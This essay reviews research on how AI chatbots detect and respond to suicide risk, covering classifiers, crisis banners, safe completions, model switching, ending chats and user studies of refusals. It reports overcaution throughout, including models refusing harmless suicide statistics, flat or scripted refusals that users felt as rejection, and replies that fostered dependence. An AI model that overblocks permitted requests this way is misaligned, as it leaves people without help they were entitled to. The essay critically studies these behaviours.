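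It does show this for the judge. Psychologists who couldn't see any of the software's verdicts reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations and found risk in six. The judge had flagged those six and five others, so 6 of its 11 flags were correct, a predictive value of 55%. Its specificity was 99.2%, so the formula gives the same predictive value at a base rate of 1%. With only 11 flags, the data are compatible with a true value anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

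The chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six cases. From this, Stamatis and colleagues calculate that complete failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations. Only about 1% of conversations involved risk, so this limit would still allow failure in around half of those. The 77 out of 80 is much stronger evidence that the chatbot usually catches what the classifier misses.

Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the company partly funded a fifth author's research. The conversations came only from users who agreed to share their data for research, and these users may differ from others in how distressed they are or how much they trust the app. Still, a company that publishes its own classifier's misses tells outsiders more than one that publishes only test scores.

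### Thirty questions about suicide

Counting only missed cases leaves out people who ask a harmless question and get no answer. In October 2024, McBain and colleagues put 30 questions to chatbots. Their results can show both missed cases and false alarms, because 13 psychologists and psychiatrists had rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be. These experts rated a question about which US state has the highest suicide rate as very low risk, and questions about how to make an attempt succeed as very high risk.

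404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that ChatGPT gave direct answers to 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones. An answer counted as direct if it gave the information, and as indirect if it told the user, for example, that the chatbot couldn't provide suicide statistics. If ChatGPT had become more guarded as risk increased, it would have answered a smaller share of the high-risk questions directly. It was also reluctant to recommend the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, so it was overblocking a request for help while answering some questions about lethality. Google's Gemini seldom answered any question about suicide directly.

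Stamatis and colleagues repeated the test on Ash and six newer general models. The table gives the average percentage of direct answers for each model.

| Model | Very low risk | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 5 | 27 | 18 | 0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 89 | 62 | 34 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 93 | 69 | 79 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 92 | 66 | 56 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53 | 65 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
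| DeepSeek V3 | 36 | 55 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 63 | 69 | 19 | 2 | 0 |

GPT-5 follows the clinicians' ratings more closely than the 2024 version of ChatGPT did, although a language model graded the answers this time, so the two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable. The improvement wasn't steady, since GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions more than twice as often as GPT-5. Almost all of its direct answers at the very high risk level were to one question.

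Ash did the opposite. It almost never answered the risky questions, but it also rarely gave the number of yearly suicides in the United States, which someone might want for an essay. It gave that figure in only 7 of 100 attempts, while the GPT-5 models gave it every time.

However, Ash did answer some questions about suicide directly. When the user disclosed suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, it did so 93% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5. It also did so 85% of the time when the user was worried about a suicidal friend, which is one of the six examples and similar to the parent's question. But it answered the question about online resources directly only 25% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-5.

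Stamatis and colleagues warn that directness isn't itself a measure of safety, and that Ash's low scores could reflect good judgement, a cautious policy or indiscriminate avoidance. Asking why someone wants to know about suicide rates may be reasonable in an app whose users come for mental health support, but it would be harder to defend in a general chatbot used for homework. In the paper's tests of harmful prompts, Ash gave fewer harmful answers overall than any of the general models, so its caution had some benefit. All the models ran without their usual product safeguards, so the results may not match what app users see.

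The test also treats each question separately. McBain told the Harvard Gazette that chatbots shouldn't penalise people for sharing an emotional state, but that a run of questions moving from suicidal thoughts toward methods should trigger a different kind of flag. Such a run could quickly raise the estimated risk. Suppose one in 100 people who ask the first question is in immediate danger, and people in danger are five times as likely as others to ask each of the next two. If the two questions count as independent evidence, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 25 to 99, or about a 20% chance. Under the invented values used earlier, that is high enough to justify asking how the person is, rather than only adding a helpline number.

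## What a chatbot does once a message is flagged

Companies can choose from at least seven responses to a flagged message, and they often combine several. The table lists the responses roughly from mildest to most drastic.

| Response | What the user sees | What happens to the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with care | An answer in a more supportive tone, perhaps with a question about how they are | It carries on |
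| Add a crisis referral | A helpline number in the reply, or a banner near it | It carries on |
| Give a safe completion | An answer without the dangerous detail | It carries on, usually with an offer of other help |
| Switch to another model | A reply that may be slower or sound different | It carries on with a different model |
| Refuse | A statement that the chatbot can't help | It stays open, but the question goes unanswered |
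| End the chat | A notice that the chat is over | The user has to start a new one |
| Alert a person | Possibly nothing | Someone else may learn what the user wrote |

The order is debatable. Someone in immediate danger might be much better off with an alert than with a refusal.

### Care and crisis referrals

It is hard to tell from outside when a chatbot is continuing a flagged conversation with extra care, because it shows no notice. OpenAI's safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of serious risk, work this way. In OpenAI's internal tests, people showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, so the extra caution seems to make replies little worse for other users.

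On Claude.ai, a detection system separate from Claude displays a crisis referral banner, according to Anthropic's help page. The user can dismiss the banner and keep chatting. It won't return for about two hours, so a novelist who spends six hours on a suicide scene would see it three or four times at most. Following or ignoring its links doesn't affect the user's account, and Anthropic doesn't send the conversation to the helpline.

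Under Anthropic's protocol, the banner's triggers are broad enough to include people who want advice on helping someone else in distress, so the parent in the six examples might see the banner along with an answer. Anthropic says it would rather offer support unnecessarily than miss someone who could use it, which is reasonable for such a mild response. But because of the two-hour gap, if a person's risk rises an hour after they dismiss the banner, only Claude's own reply can point them to help.

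Inflection AI's chatbot Pi gives referrals through ThroughLine, the same helpline directory that Anthropic uses, according to Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol*.

Some products fail to show the referral when it is needed. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026) describes a test in which a consumer health chatbot displayed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts.

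The table shows Anthropic's published figures for how often each model responded appropriately. These figures cover what Claude writes, not whether the banner appears.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Conversations of several messages | 56 | 78 | 86 |
| Real conversations continued partway through | 36 | 73 | 91 |

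The three models perform almost the same on single messages but differ greatly in longer conversations. For the last test, Anthropic had the newer models continue real chats that users had shared through the feedback button, some of which older models had handled badly. This test measures how well a model recovers from a bad start rather than how often chats go wrong.

A model could fail the conversation test by refusing too much or sharing too much, among other things, so the 14% of scenarios that Opus 4.5 got wrong could include both overblocking and missed cases. These models are also about a year old.

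The best evidence of how Google's and Meta's chatbots treat adults in crisis comes from an outside test by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions from eight developers, including Google and Meta. In the results, published in August 2026, recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected people to human support more often than older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 did.

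OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their consumer apps with the versions developers use. The apps showed resource banners but were otherwise not generally safer. Banners may therefore be the main protection an app adds, and any other protection may depend mostly on how the company trained the model. Automated judges scored the conversations, and Transluce checked their reliability partly against human labels.

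### From refusal to safe completion

A safe completion is a response that includes whatever help is safe to give and leaves out only the dangerous part. In August 2025, when it released GPT-5, OpenAI explained how it trains models to respond this way. It had trained its earlier models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how brittle refusals were in OpenAI's o3 model. The model received two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material. It answered the neutral one in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. One of these replies had to be a mistake, either because it gave out dangerous details or because it withheld harmless ones.

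The new training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second, it produces replies and receives a reward for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety measures how well the reply follows the content policy, and a serious violation scores 0. A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by supporting the user's wellbeing and goals in another way. The formula multiplies the two scores, so a reply must be both safe and helpful to score well, and a serious violation makes the total 0.

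Here is how the formula might work for two of the six example messages, with invented scores.

| Message | Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks for suicide statistics | Gives the figures | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A student asks for suicide statistics | Gives only a helpline number | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| A person asks for a method | Gives the method | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
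| A person asks for a method | Says it can't help | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A person asks for a method | Withholds the method, asks how they are and offers a helpline | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The older training would have counted a bare refusal of the last request as a success. This formula rewards the model far more for continuing to talk, and the model loses most of the reward if it deflects the student.

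Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and the one trained with the method was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the others. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, which differ in many other ways. GPT-5 Thinking's safety score was 9 percentage points higher on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

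Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale in the matched pair. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1 and general advice about safety or wellbeing 2, even if the advice doesn't help with the task. A hotline number alone would probably also score 2, although the student would still not have any statistics.

Human reviewers also compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written which reply.

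| Comparison | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched models, safe completion against refusal | 90% against 87% | 53% against 30% |
| GPT-5 Thinking against o3 | 90% against 85% | 56% against 32% |

The reviewers rated the remaining pairs equally helpful. The share of replies they rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the matched pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. So the extra helpfulness doesn't seem to have reduced safety. However, when an automated grader applied OpenAI's policy, the matched safe-completion model did slightly worse than its counterpart on malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

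These results don't directly show how well the method works for suicide, because they cover only illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information. The danger in those categories is often visible in the reply itself, but the danger of a reply about self-harm can depend on who is reading it, as with the drug question. A safety score for such a reply therefore has to account for what the user said earlier.

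The illicit-behaviour policy still relies on intent when someone clearly states that they want to cause harm. The model should then politely refuse and disengage, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. That makes sense for a person who wants to blow up a building, but a company that copied the rule into its self-harm policy would withdraw from people just as they disclosed that they were in danger.

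### Switching to another model

In 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would start sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen a different one. The company's tests had found that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

In September 2025, paying users complained that ChatGPT was moving them off GPT-4o without notice when they wrote about their feelings. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and applied message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. That is weak disclosure, because someone who doesn't suspect a switch has no reason to ask. Many of these users were attached to how a particular model wrote, and a sudden change of tone after they shared something personal could feel like rejection,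 even if the new reply is safer.

The dispute over GPT-4o now matters somewhat less in practice because, according to Transluce, the older models are no longer available in their developers' consumer apps. OpenAI also improved the default model, which reduces the need to switch models. It updated GPT-5 on October 3, 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company says the update reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65–80%.

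The addendum compares the August and October versions on difficult conversations, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Category | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Other mental health emergencies | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.507 | 0.976 |

The failure rate on self-harm intent fell by nearly half, from 12.6% to 6.7%. The other two categories improved much more, partly because the August model had handled them so badly. In a separate test of suicide and self-harm conversations, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

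OpenAI warns that these error rates don't represent average traffic. The rates also measure agreement with the company's own idea of a good reply, not what happened to the user. *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 52% fewer undesirable ones about suicide and self-harm from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Their review is better evidence than agreement with a policy, but it doesn't measure how often the model deflects harmless questions.

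### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company's models should behave. Its overview lists preventing serious harm to users and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among the company's aims. These aims can conflict when a user mentions suicide. A refusal may look safer to a lawyer than a long supportive conversation but leave the user worse off.

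In October 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec to make models look more closely for indirect signs of suicide or self-harm risk. The revision also covered delusions and encouraged models to support users' relationships with other people. It addressed cases that a list of banned content would miss, since someone can be in danger without asking for anything the chatbot should withhold.

OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A new subsection explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what a user wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). "Care" includes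 paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected.

For most of the six example messages, the values support the same response. The student should get the statistics, and the parent should get an answer that takes seriously the possibility that the child is in danger. The drug question is harder because respect for the user's agency favours a clear answer about which combinations are dangerous, while harm minimisation requires the model to consider whether this user might want to use that information to end their life.

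Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model risks paternalism when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model can raise consequences the user may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as their decision. This would be a reason not to assume that every drug user who asks about safety is suicidal. It can't mean that a model should help with a suicide because the user insists, since the values operate within firm safety boundaries.

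Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That could matter a good deal for self-harm, where companies' published scores tend to leave out the difficult cases.

### Refusing, ending the chat and alerting someone

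*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Its own approach doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but makes the refusals more constructive. That would help someone who asks for a method and gets a supportive reply. It would do less for the student, whose question the model shouldn't have refused.

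Ending the chat goes further, because the user can't reply. Anthropic gave some Claude models this ability in 2025. It did so mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare of their own, and intended it for rare, extreme cases, according to ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being*. Anthropic instructed Claude not to use it when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. This should protect the people most at risk from being cut off, but only if Claude recognises the danger.

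Under Inflection AI's protocol, Pi will "interrupt" conversations that could encourage suicide or self-harm. An interruption might be a pause with a helpline number or a complete stop. The difference matters because a pause can break up a harmful exchange and still let the person keep talking to Pi.

Alerting a person is the only response here that can bring help to someone who won't seek it, but it also intrudes most on privacy. Claude's crisis banner leaves it to the user to contact the helpline. When someone else reports a concern about a user, Anthropic assesses how specific and imminent the suicide risk appears to be.

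OpenAI made no police referrals over self-harm in August 2025. Separate rules for teenagers cover alerts to parents. For adults, a false alarm could lead to an unwanted visit or expose something they had told nobody else. Under the threshold rule described earlier, these possible harms justify requiring much stronger evidence for an alert than for a banner.

### A model that stopped inviting people to talk

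A chatbot can also withdraw from a conversation without refusing or ending it. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues tested OLMo-2-32b for this with 43 US therapists, three of them trainees. The model's developer has released its training data and code as well as the model.

The team wrote statements for five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, in a different random order. The risk factors included hopelessness, a past suicide attempt and past self-harm without suicidal intent. The therapists put the statements into their own words, sent them to the model and marked whether each reply named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the person to seek support, gave a specific resource, and invited them to keep talking. They marked 829 replies in total.

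Nearly every reply showed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support. Only 41% named a specific resource such as a hotline, and only 14% invited the person to continue. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the first message to 0.8% at the seventh.

Over the same conversations, the model became more likely to name the risk, so it wasn't simply failing to detect the danger. By the end, it was more likely to acknowledge what the person had disclosed but less likely to ask to hear more. Even a filter that caught nearly every risky message wouldn't correct that, because the problem is in the reply.

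Clinicians, by contrast, are trained to discuss suicide directly. Judd and colleagues cite research which found that asking about suicide doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. They also cite a review of nearly 50 years of trials in which treatments that addressed suicidality directly worked consistently better than those that avoided it. Continuing the conversation may help a person get through a brief impulse. If the chatbot becomes less open after each disclosure, the person may conclude that they have said something shameful and decide not to tell anyone else.

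A reasonable objection to applying this to chatbots is that a therapist who invites a patient to say more can also arrange care, while a chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking for hours may delay their contact with anyone who can. OpenAI counts emotional reliance as a failure for a similar reason. But a reply can both ask about the person's suicidal thoughts and help them reach someone, and the two are compatible under the study's five measures.

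The results don't establish how other chatbots behave. Judd and colleagues tested one model, released in 2025 and roughly comparable to the small GPT-4o mini on academic benchmarks. Companies train their models differently, and results can change a lot between versions, as Anthropic's large gains in longer conversations show. The test also used only five of the 5,040 possible orders for the seven risk factors, and therapists playing clients may write differently from people in crisis.

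The cause is also uncertain because every message added one risk factor, so the number of risks always rose with the length of the conversation. OLMo might have stopped inviting further talk in any seven-message conversation, even one about moving house. Comparing the results with equally long conversations that contain no signs of risk would help to separate the effect of risk from the effect of length.

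Other models seem to have related problems. *Original Research*, from Sentio, the university where several of Judd's co-authors work, tested six commercial models on high-risk disclosures and found that none met basic clinical safety standards. Judd and colleagues see the inconsistent replies in earlier single-message tests as a sign of a more general issue, but such tests can't show whether a model withdraws as a person discloses more.

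## What refusals do to people seeking help

A refusal can upset someone seeking help, change what they do next, such as whether they call a helpline, and affect whether they come to physical harm. Most research has asked people how a refusal felt. There is less evidence on what people do afterward, largely from their own accounts, and even less on physical harm.

### How users and clinicians rate refusals

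Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Beyond the Single Turn*. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

Thirteen of the 32 users had encountered a refusal while looking for support. The study defines refusal broadly, as any failure to engage with a request in the way the user could expect in context. This includes replies that gently change the subject, and would include some of the replies OpenAI calls safe completions.

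Survey respondents also rated the psychological effect of refusals in short scenarios, from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither.

| Ratings | Mean |
|---|---|
| By users | 3.64 |
| By professionals | 4.07 |
| Short-term effects, both groups | 3.49 |
| Long-term effects, both groups | 4.07 |

The gap between users' and professionals' ratings may not mean much. Ratings varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 1.92 and 1.70, and users saw scenarios that matched their own use of chatbots while professionals saw a random selection. The long-term ratings are also guesses about how the person in the scenario would be doing days or months later.

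The scenarios came mostly from complaints. Tang and colleagues searched Reddit and news sites for words such as "refuse", "deny" and "reject", found 18 usable incidents among 2,791 results, and condensed them into seven scenarios. People rarely post about a refusal that seemed fair, so the ratings can't show how harmful refusals usually are. Given that bias, the near-neutral averages are a little surprising.

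### Five stages of a refusal

The interviews are more informative than the ratings. Tang and colleagues use them to divide the experience of being refused into five stages, starting before the refusal.

**Expectations.** One man came to think of ChatGPT as a friend after reading newspaper articles about people talking to AI characters and hearing from friends about their wonderful conversations with it. He was angry when it wouldn't discuss something, because he thought a friend shouldn't limit what they talk about. Several professionals worried about this kind of relationship. One pointed out that therapy developed its rules about boundaries over a long time, partly because some professionals had abused patients, whereas a chatbot can be someone's doctor, partner and financial adviser at once. Both users and professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits before people confide in them.

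When another man, chatting about getting older, mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He hadn't asked for medical advice. The chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side, and he became uneasy about what might happen to the things he had already told it. He would have preferred it to check what he meant, and a single clarifying question would probably have been enough.

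A woman who manages a disability, and who said she would be lonelier without ChatGPT, felt ashamed the first time she got a flat refusal. She took it as an accusation that she had brought up something inappropriate. Yet she came to prefer flat refusals to soft ones because she could tell that a safety rule had been triggered. Soft refusals, she said, mixed stock phrases into the voice she relied on for support. She is only one person, and she thought newer users might find soft refusals gentler. But her objection is a problem for companies that are replacing refusals with safe completions. They would partly address it by stating openly what a safe completion leaves out.

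The same woman was reluctant to call 988, the US crisis line, because she feared that a call could bring police to her door for a welfare check. She said the line had once checked her location. Her fear has some basis, since crisis lines can send emergency services when they believe someone is in imminent danger. The man who had mentioned drinking objected to referrals because he already knew that doctors existed, and being told to see one made him feel like a child.

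A woman who used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance switched to Gemini after several refusals and got at least some of the guidance she wanted. A man whom ChatGPT had refused to help during an online argument later accepted that the refusal was a safety measure, but he still felt that nobody could help him. One professional compared the aftermath of a refusal with what happens when she has to report that a patient intends suicide. The patient often feels betrayed and may vow to tell her nothing more. She can try to rebuild that trust afterwards, but she doubted that a chatbot could.

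The best case for refusals comes from the man who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend. He later decided that it had been right to tell him to get help, and he wished he had listened sooner. His anger at the time was not good evidence that the chatbot had made a mistake. But he lives ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, so he could reach the help it recommended.

The professionals generally supported handing people over to human care, even though one said a bare crisis number could feel like the AI hanging up. They seem to have been comparing a referral with the worst reply a chatbot might give someone in crisis, while the users were often comparing it with the supportive conversation they had just been having. Both comparisons are reasonable, which may be why the two groups could disagree about the same reply.

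### An earlier study and a proposed mechanism

Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) report similar complaints in *It happened to be the perfect thing*. They interviewed 19 people aged 17 to 60 in eight countries, most of whom used the chatbot Pi. Most said chatbots had improved their lives, but a majority had also had a supportive conversation disrupted by safety features, such as scripted warnings or redirections to a professional.

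Li, 18, felt rejected after showing strong emotion and said it was like losing a last chance to talk to someone. Anna, 24, told the chatbot that she had already called her local crisis line and that it hadn't helped. The chatbot kept telling her to see a professional, and she had to argue with it to get any sympathy.

After the system flagged one of his messages for reasons he couldn't work out, A.D., 25, began to avoid writing anything that might set it off again. This is a problem for safety as well as comfort, because a classifier can only assess what people write. If distressed users learn to leave out the signs of distress, it will miss a larger share of those users than it did in testing.

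Some people in the study had much better experiences of being directed elsewhere. One user said that Pi encouraged her to talk to her therapist when things got too dark, and another said that using a chatbot had made him comfortable enough to start therapy. The chatbot didn't withdraw its support first in either account. But the study had 19 participants, nearly all of whom liked chatbots, and they were describing models from 2024 or earlier.

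Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, gave the problem a name, "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They call it secondary because it comes from the safety measure and not from the person's original problem, much like a side effect of a medicine. Their proposed mechanism runs roughly as follows:

1. A person confides in a chatbot, gets warm replies and begins to feel safe.
2. Something they write triggers a safety rule, and the chatbot switches to a script or ends the exchange.
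3. The person experiences this as rejection, possibly when they most need steady support.
4. They feel ashamed or helpless, and become less willing to seek help from either AI or people.

The argument draws on attachment theory, an account of infants' bonds with their caregivers that psychologists later extended to adult relationships. It also draws on the ethics of therapy, where ending treatment suddenly and without a transition counts as abandoning the patient.

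Ni and Yang present this as a hypothesis and don't test it. Their direct evidence is one anonymised social media post and earlier research, including the interviews by Siddals and colleagues, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent support for each other. Their paper is an unreviewed preprint that they submitted to *JMIR Mental Health* on December 18, 2025. It was no longer under consideration there a day later.

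The interviews support the first three steps, at least for some people. The last step's claim about help-seeking is much less certain because people reacted so differently. A.D. held back, the woman seeking spiritual guidance tried another chatbot, and the man who had been angriest eventually decided the referral was right.

As a remedy, Ni and Yang propose that a chatbot acknowledge the person's feelings, explain the safety rule in plain language, take responsibility for the limit, offer at least two options and help plan the next step. Much of this matches what users asked for in the interviews. But the sample script ends by inviting the person to come back and continue with the chatbot, which may be unwise because it could encourage them to depend on it.

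Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for that concern in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, a survey of 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. People whose chatbots more often encouraged them to keep talking reported relying on AI more. The correlation was modest (0.24), and causation could run in either direction.

### What people do after a referral

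A referral helps only if the person uses it. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, cite research showing that crisis lines reduce callers' immediate risk, but that few people call after seeing a number in search results. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, cite similar findings from medicine, where many patients discharged from emergency care after a suicidal crisis don't attend follow-up appointments. They add that programmes to encourage help-seeking have improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour.

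This changes the value of showing a helpline number. In the earlier example of the threshold rule, a notice with an invented benefit of 100 and a cost of 1 was worth showing at a risk above about 1%. If 100 is instead the benefit of a call, and only one person in 20 calls, the benefit of showing the number falls to 5 and the threshold rises to about 17%. A notice that is very easy to ignore could still be worth showing at a lower risk, but a number that replaces the answer would be much harder to justify.

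Varadarajan and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten of the people they surveyed had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support. Those who had were not detectably more or less likely to contact a professional (an odds ratio of 1.09, where 1 means no link) or someone they trusted (0.91). People who had seen a chatbot suggest a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting a trusted person.

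These data don't show whether professional referrals work. The 95% interval for contacting a professional runs from 0.66 to 1.86, which is compatible with a useful benefit or some harm. Participants were also recalling a year of conversations. The result for friends and family could arise partly because people with supportive friends mention them, prompting the chatbot to suggest calling one.

The reasons people gave for using AI may explain why a phone number often isn't enough. In the same survey, 62% didn't want to burden or worry someone else, 31% couldn't afford professional support, and 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's and couldn't go into hospital without leaving him unattended. Ajmani and colleagues found the same fear of being a burden in written accounts from 53 people who had turned to AI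 during a crisis.

A chatbot could ask about such obstacles, but current ones seldom do. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots with a scripted user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots made a referral, almost always in their first reply, but they differed widely in how long they persisted. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help after the first "no", while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. Across the test, only 173 (2.0%) of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help asked what was making it difficult.

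Some chatbots stopped repeating the referral but still asked about the user's safety. The four Claude models asked about it in nearly every reply after the user declined help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referrals but, once the user changed the subject, asked about safety in fewer than 1% of its replies. Chatbots that gave up on referrals sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could make someone more dependent on them. The test used a scripted user, so it can't show which approach gets more people to accept help. The chatbots also ran without the extra instructions and safeguards that companies may add to their apps.

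People at higher risk seem to want referrals less. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Three replies engaged with the person, and three offered crisis resources or contact with a human. The researchers turned the rankings into a score from −3 to +3, where a positive score meant a preference for resources or human contact.

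| Participants | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Some suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more markers of risk | +0.07 |

The most popular reply overall was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show crisis resources, which is a reasonable compromise. Opinion was divided on connecting the person to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. These preferences don't settle what a chatbot should do, because reluctance to accept help can be part of the crisis. Nepal and colleagues point to "help negation", in which people often become less open to help as their symptoms get worse, so a reply designed around what the average user finds sensible may not suit the person it is meant for.

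A refusal is likely to do the most harm when someone has nowhere else to get help. About one in six participants said AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group had thought about suicide in the past year.

Platforms can also offer help on the spot instead of a phone number. Ajmani and colleagues describe an experiment on the social network Tumblr that showed a short psychological exercise to people who searched for terms related to self-harm or suicide. The exercise reduced self-hate, though that doesn't necessarily mean it made people less likely to self-harm. The trigger was about as crude as a school's keyword filter, but the response gave people something useful.

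### Asking about suicide and putting people off

One possible reason to refuse all discussion of suicide is the fear that it will plant the idea. Research that Judd and colleagues cite suggests that asking about suicide doesn't do this, although applying that finding to a chatbot's questions means extrapolating from a clinician's. Even so, the finding makes this fear a weak reason for a chatbot to avoid asking.

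Tentative evidence suggests that conversation itself can help. Among the 98 people who answered the relevant question, Varadarajan and colleagues found that those whose chatbots more often helped them organise their thoughts were also more likely to report having delayed acting on suicidal or self-harm urges (a correlation of 0.39). A flat refusal would cut off that kind of conversation. But people who can organise their thoughts with a chatbot may have been better able to resist the urge anyway.

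The evidence that a dismissive reply puts people off seeking help later is mostly indirect. Ni and Yang cite clinical research in which harm from treatment reduced patients' trust and could make them less willing to seek care. A chatbot's refusal might do the same, or it might matter less because people expect less of software. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, only 5.9% of participants gave distrust of health services or fear of telling a professional as their main reason for using AI. Bad experiences with professionals may send some people to chatbots, but this is weak evidence about whether bad experiences with chatbots keep people away from professionals. An experiment could test this more directly by randomly assigning distressed users to receive different refusals and asking weeks later whether they had sought help.

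### Why clinical outcomes are harder to measure

Tang, Siddals, Varadarajan and Nepal each studied users or chatbots, but none tracked whether anyone later harmed themselves. Morrin (2026) argues that transcripts alone are not enough to judge safety in mental health, because similar words can reflect very different states of mind. Morrin recommends that researchers also measure how people are affected soon after a chat, including their sleep and behaviour, and link users' health records to the transcripts they agree to donate.

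Testing whether better replies prevent suicide attempts is difficult in large part because a trial would need so many people. Suppose that 2% of people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts attempt suicide in the following months, and that a better reply would lower this to 1.8%. By the usual statistical standards (80% power and a 5% significance level), a trial would need about 73,000 people in each group to detect the difference. If the better reply instead raised the share who contacted a person for help from 10% to 15%, about 700 in each group would be enough. These rates are invented, but they show why it is more practical to measure first whether people seek help.

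The companies have enough users for the larger trial. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people a week based on the 800 million users that Ajmani and colleagues cite for October 2025. Companies also change how their chatbots respond to these people whenever they release a model. In all five model lines where Nepal and colleagues compared two versions, the newer chatbot stopped recommending outside help sooner, and in the two OpenAI lines persistence in recommending it fell by about half. With consent and proper safeguards, a company could follow users through such a change and find out whether more or fewer of them got help.

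## Drug questions and harm reduction

A person who asks which drugs are dangerous to combine may be about to break the law, and may say so. A topic-level filter blocks the question, and so does an intent-level filter that counts drug use as misuse, even though it classifies the person's intention correctly. But the answer could keep that person alive if they take the drugs anyway. For drug questions, the likely effect of an answer therefore matters more than the subject or the intention.

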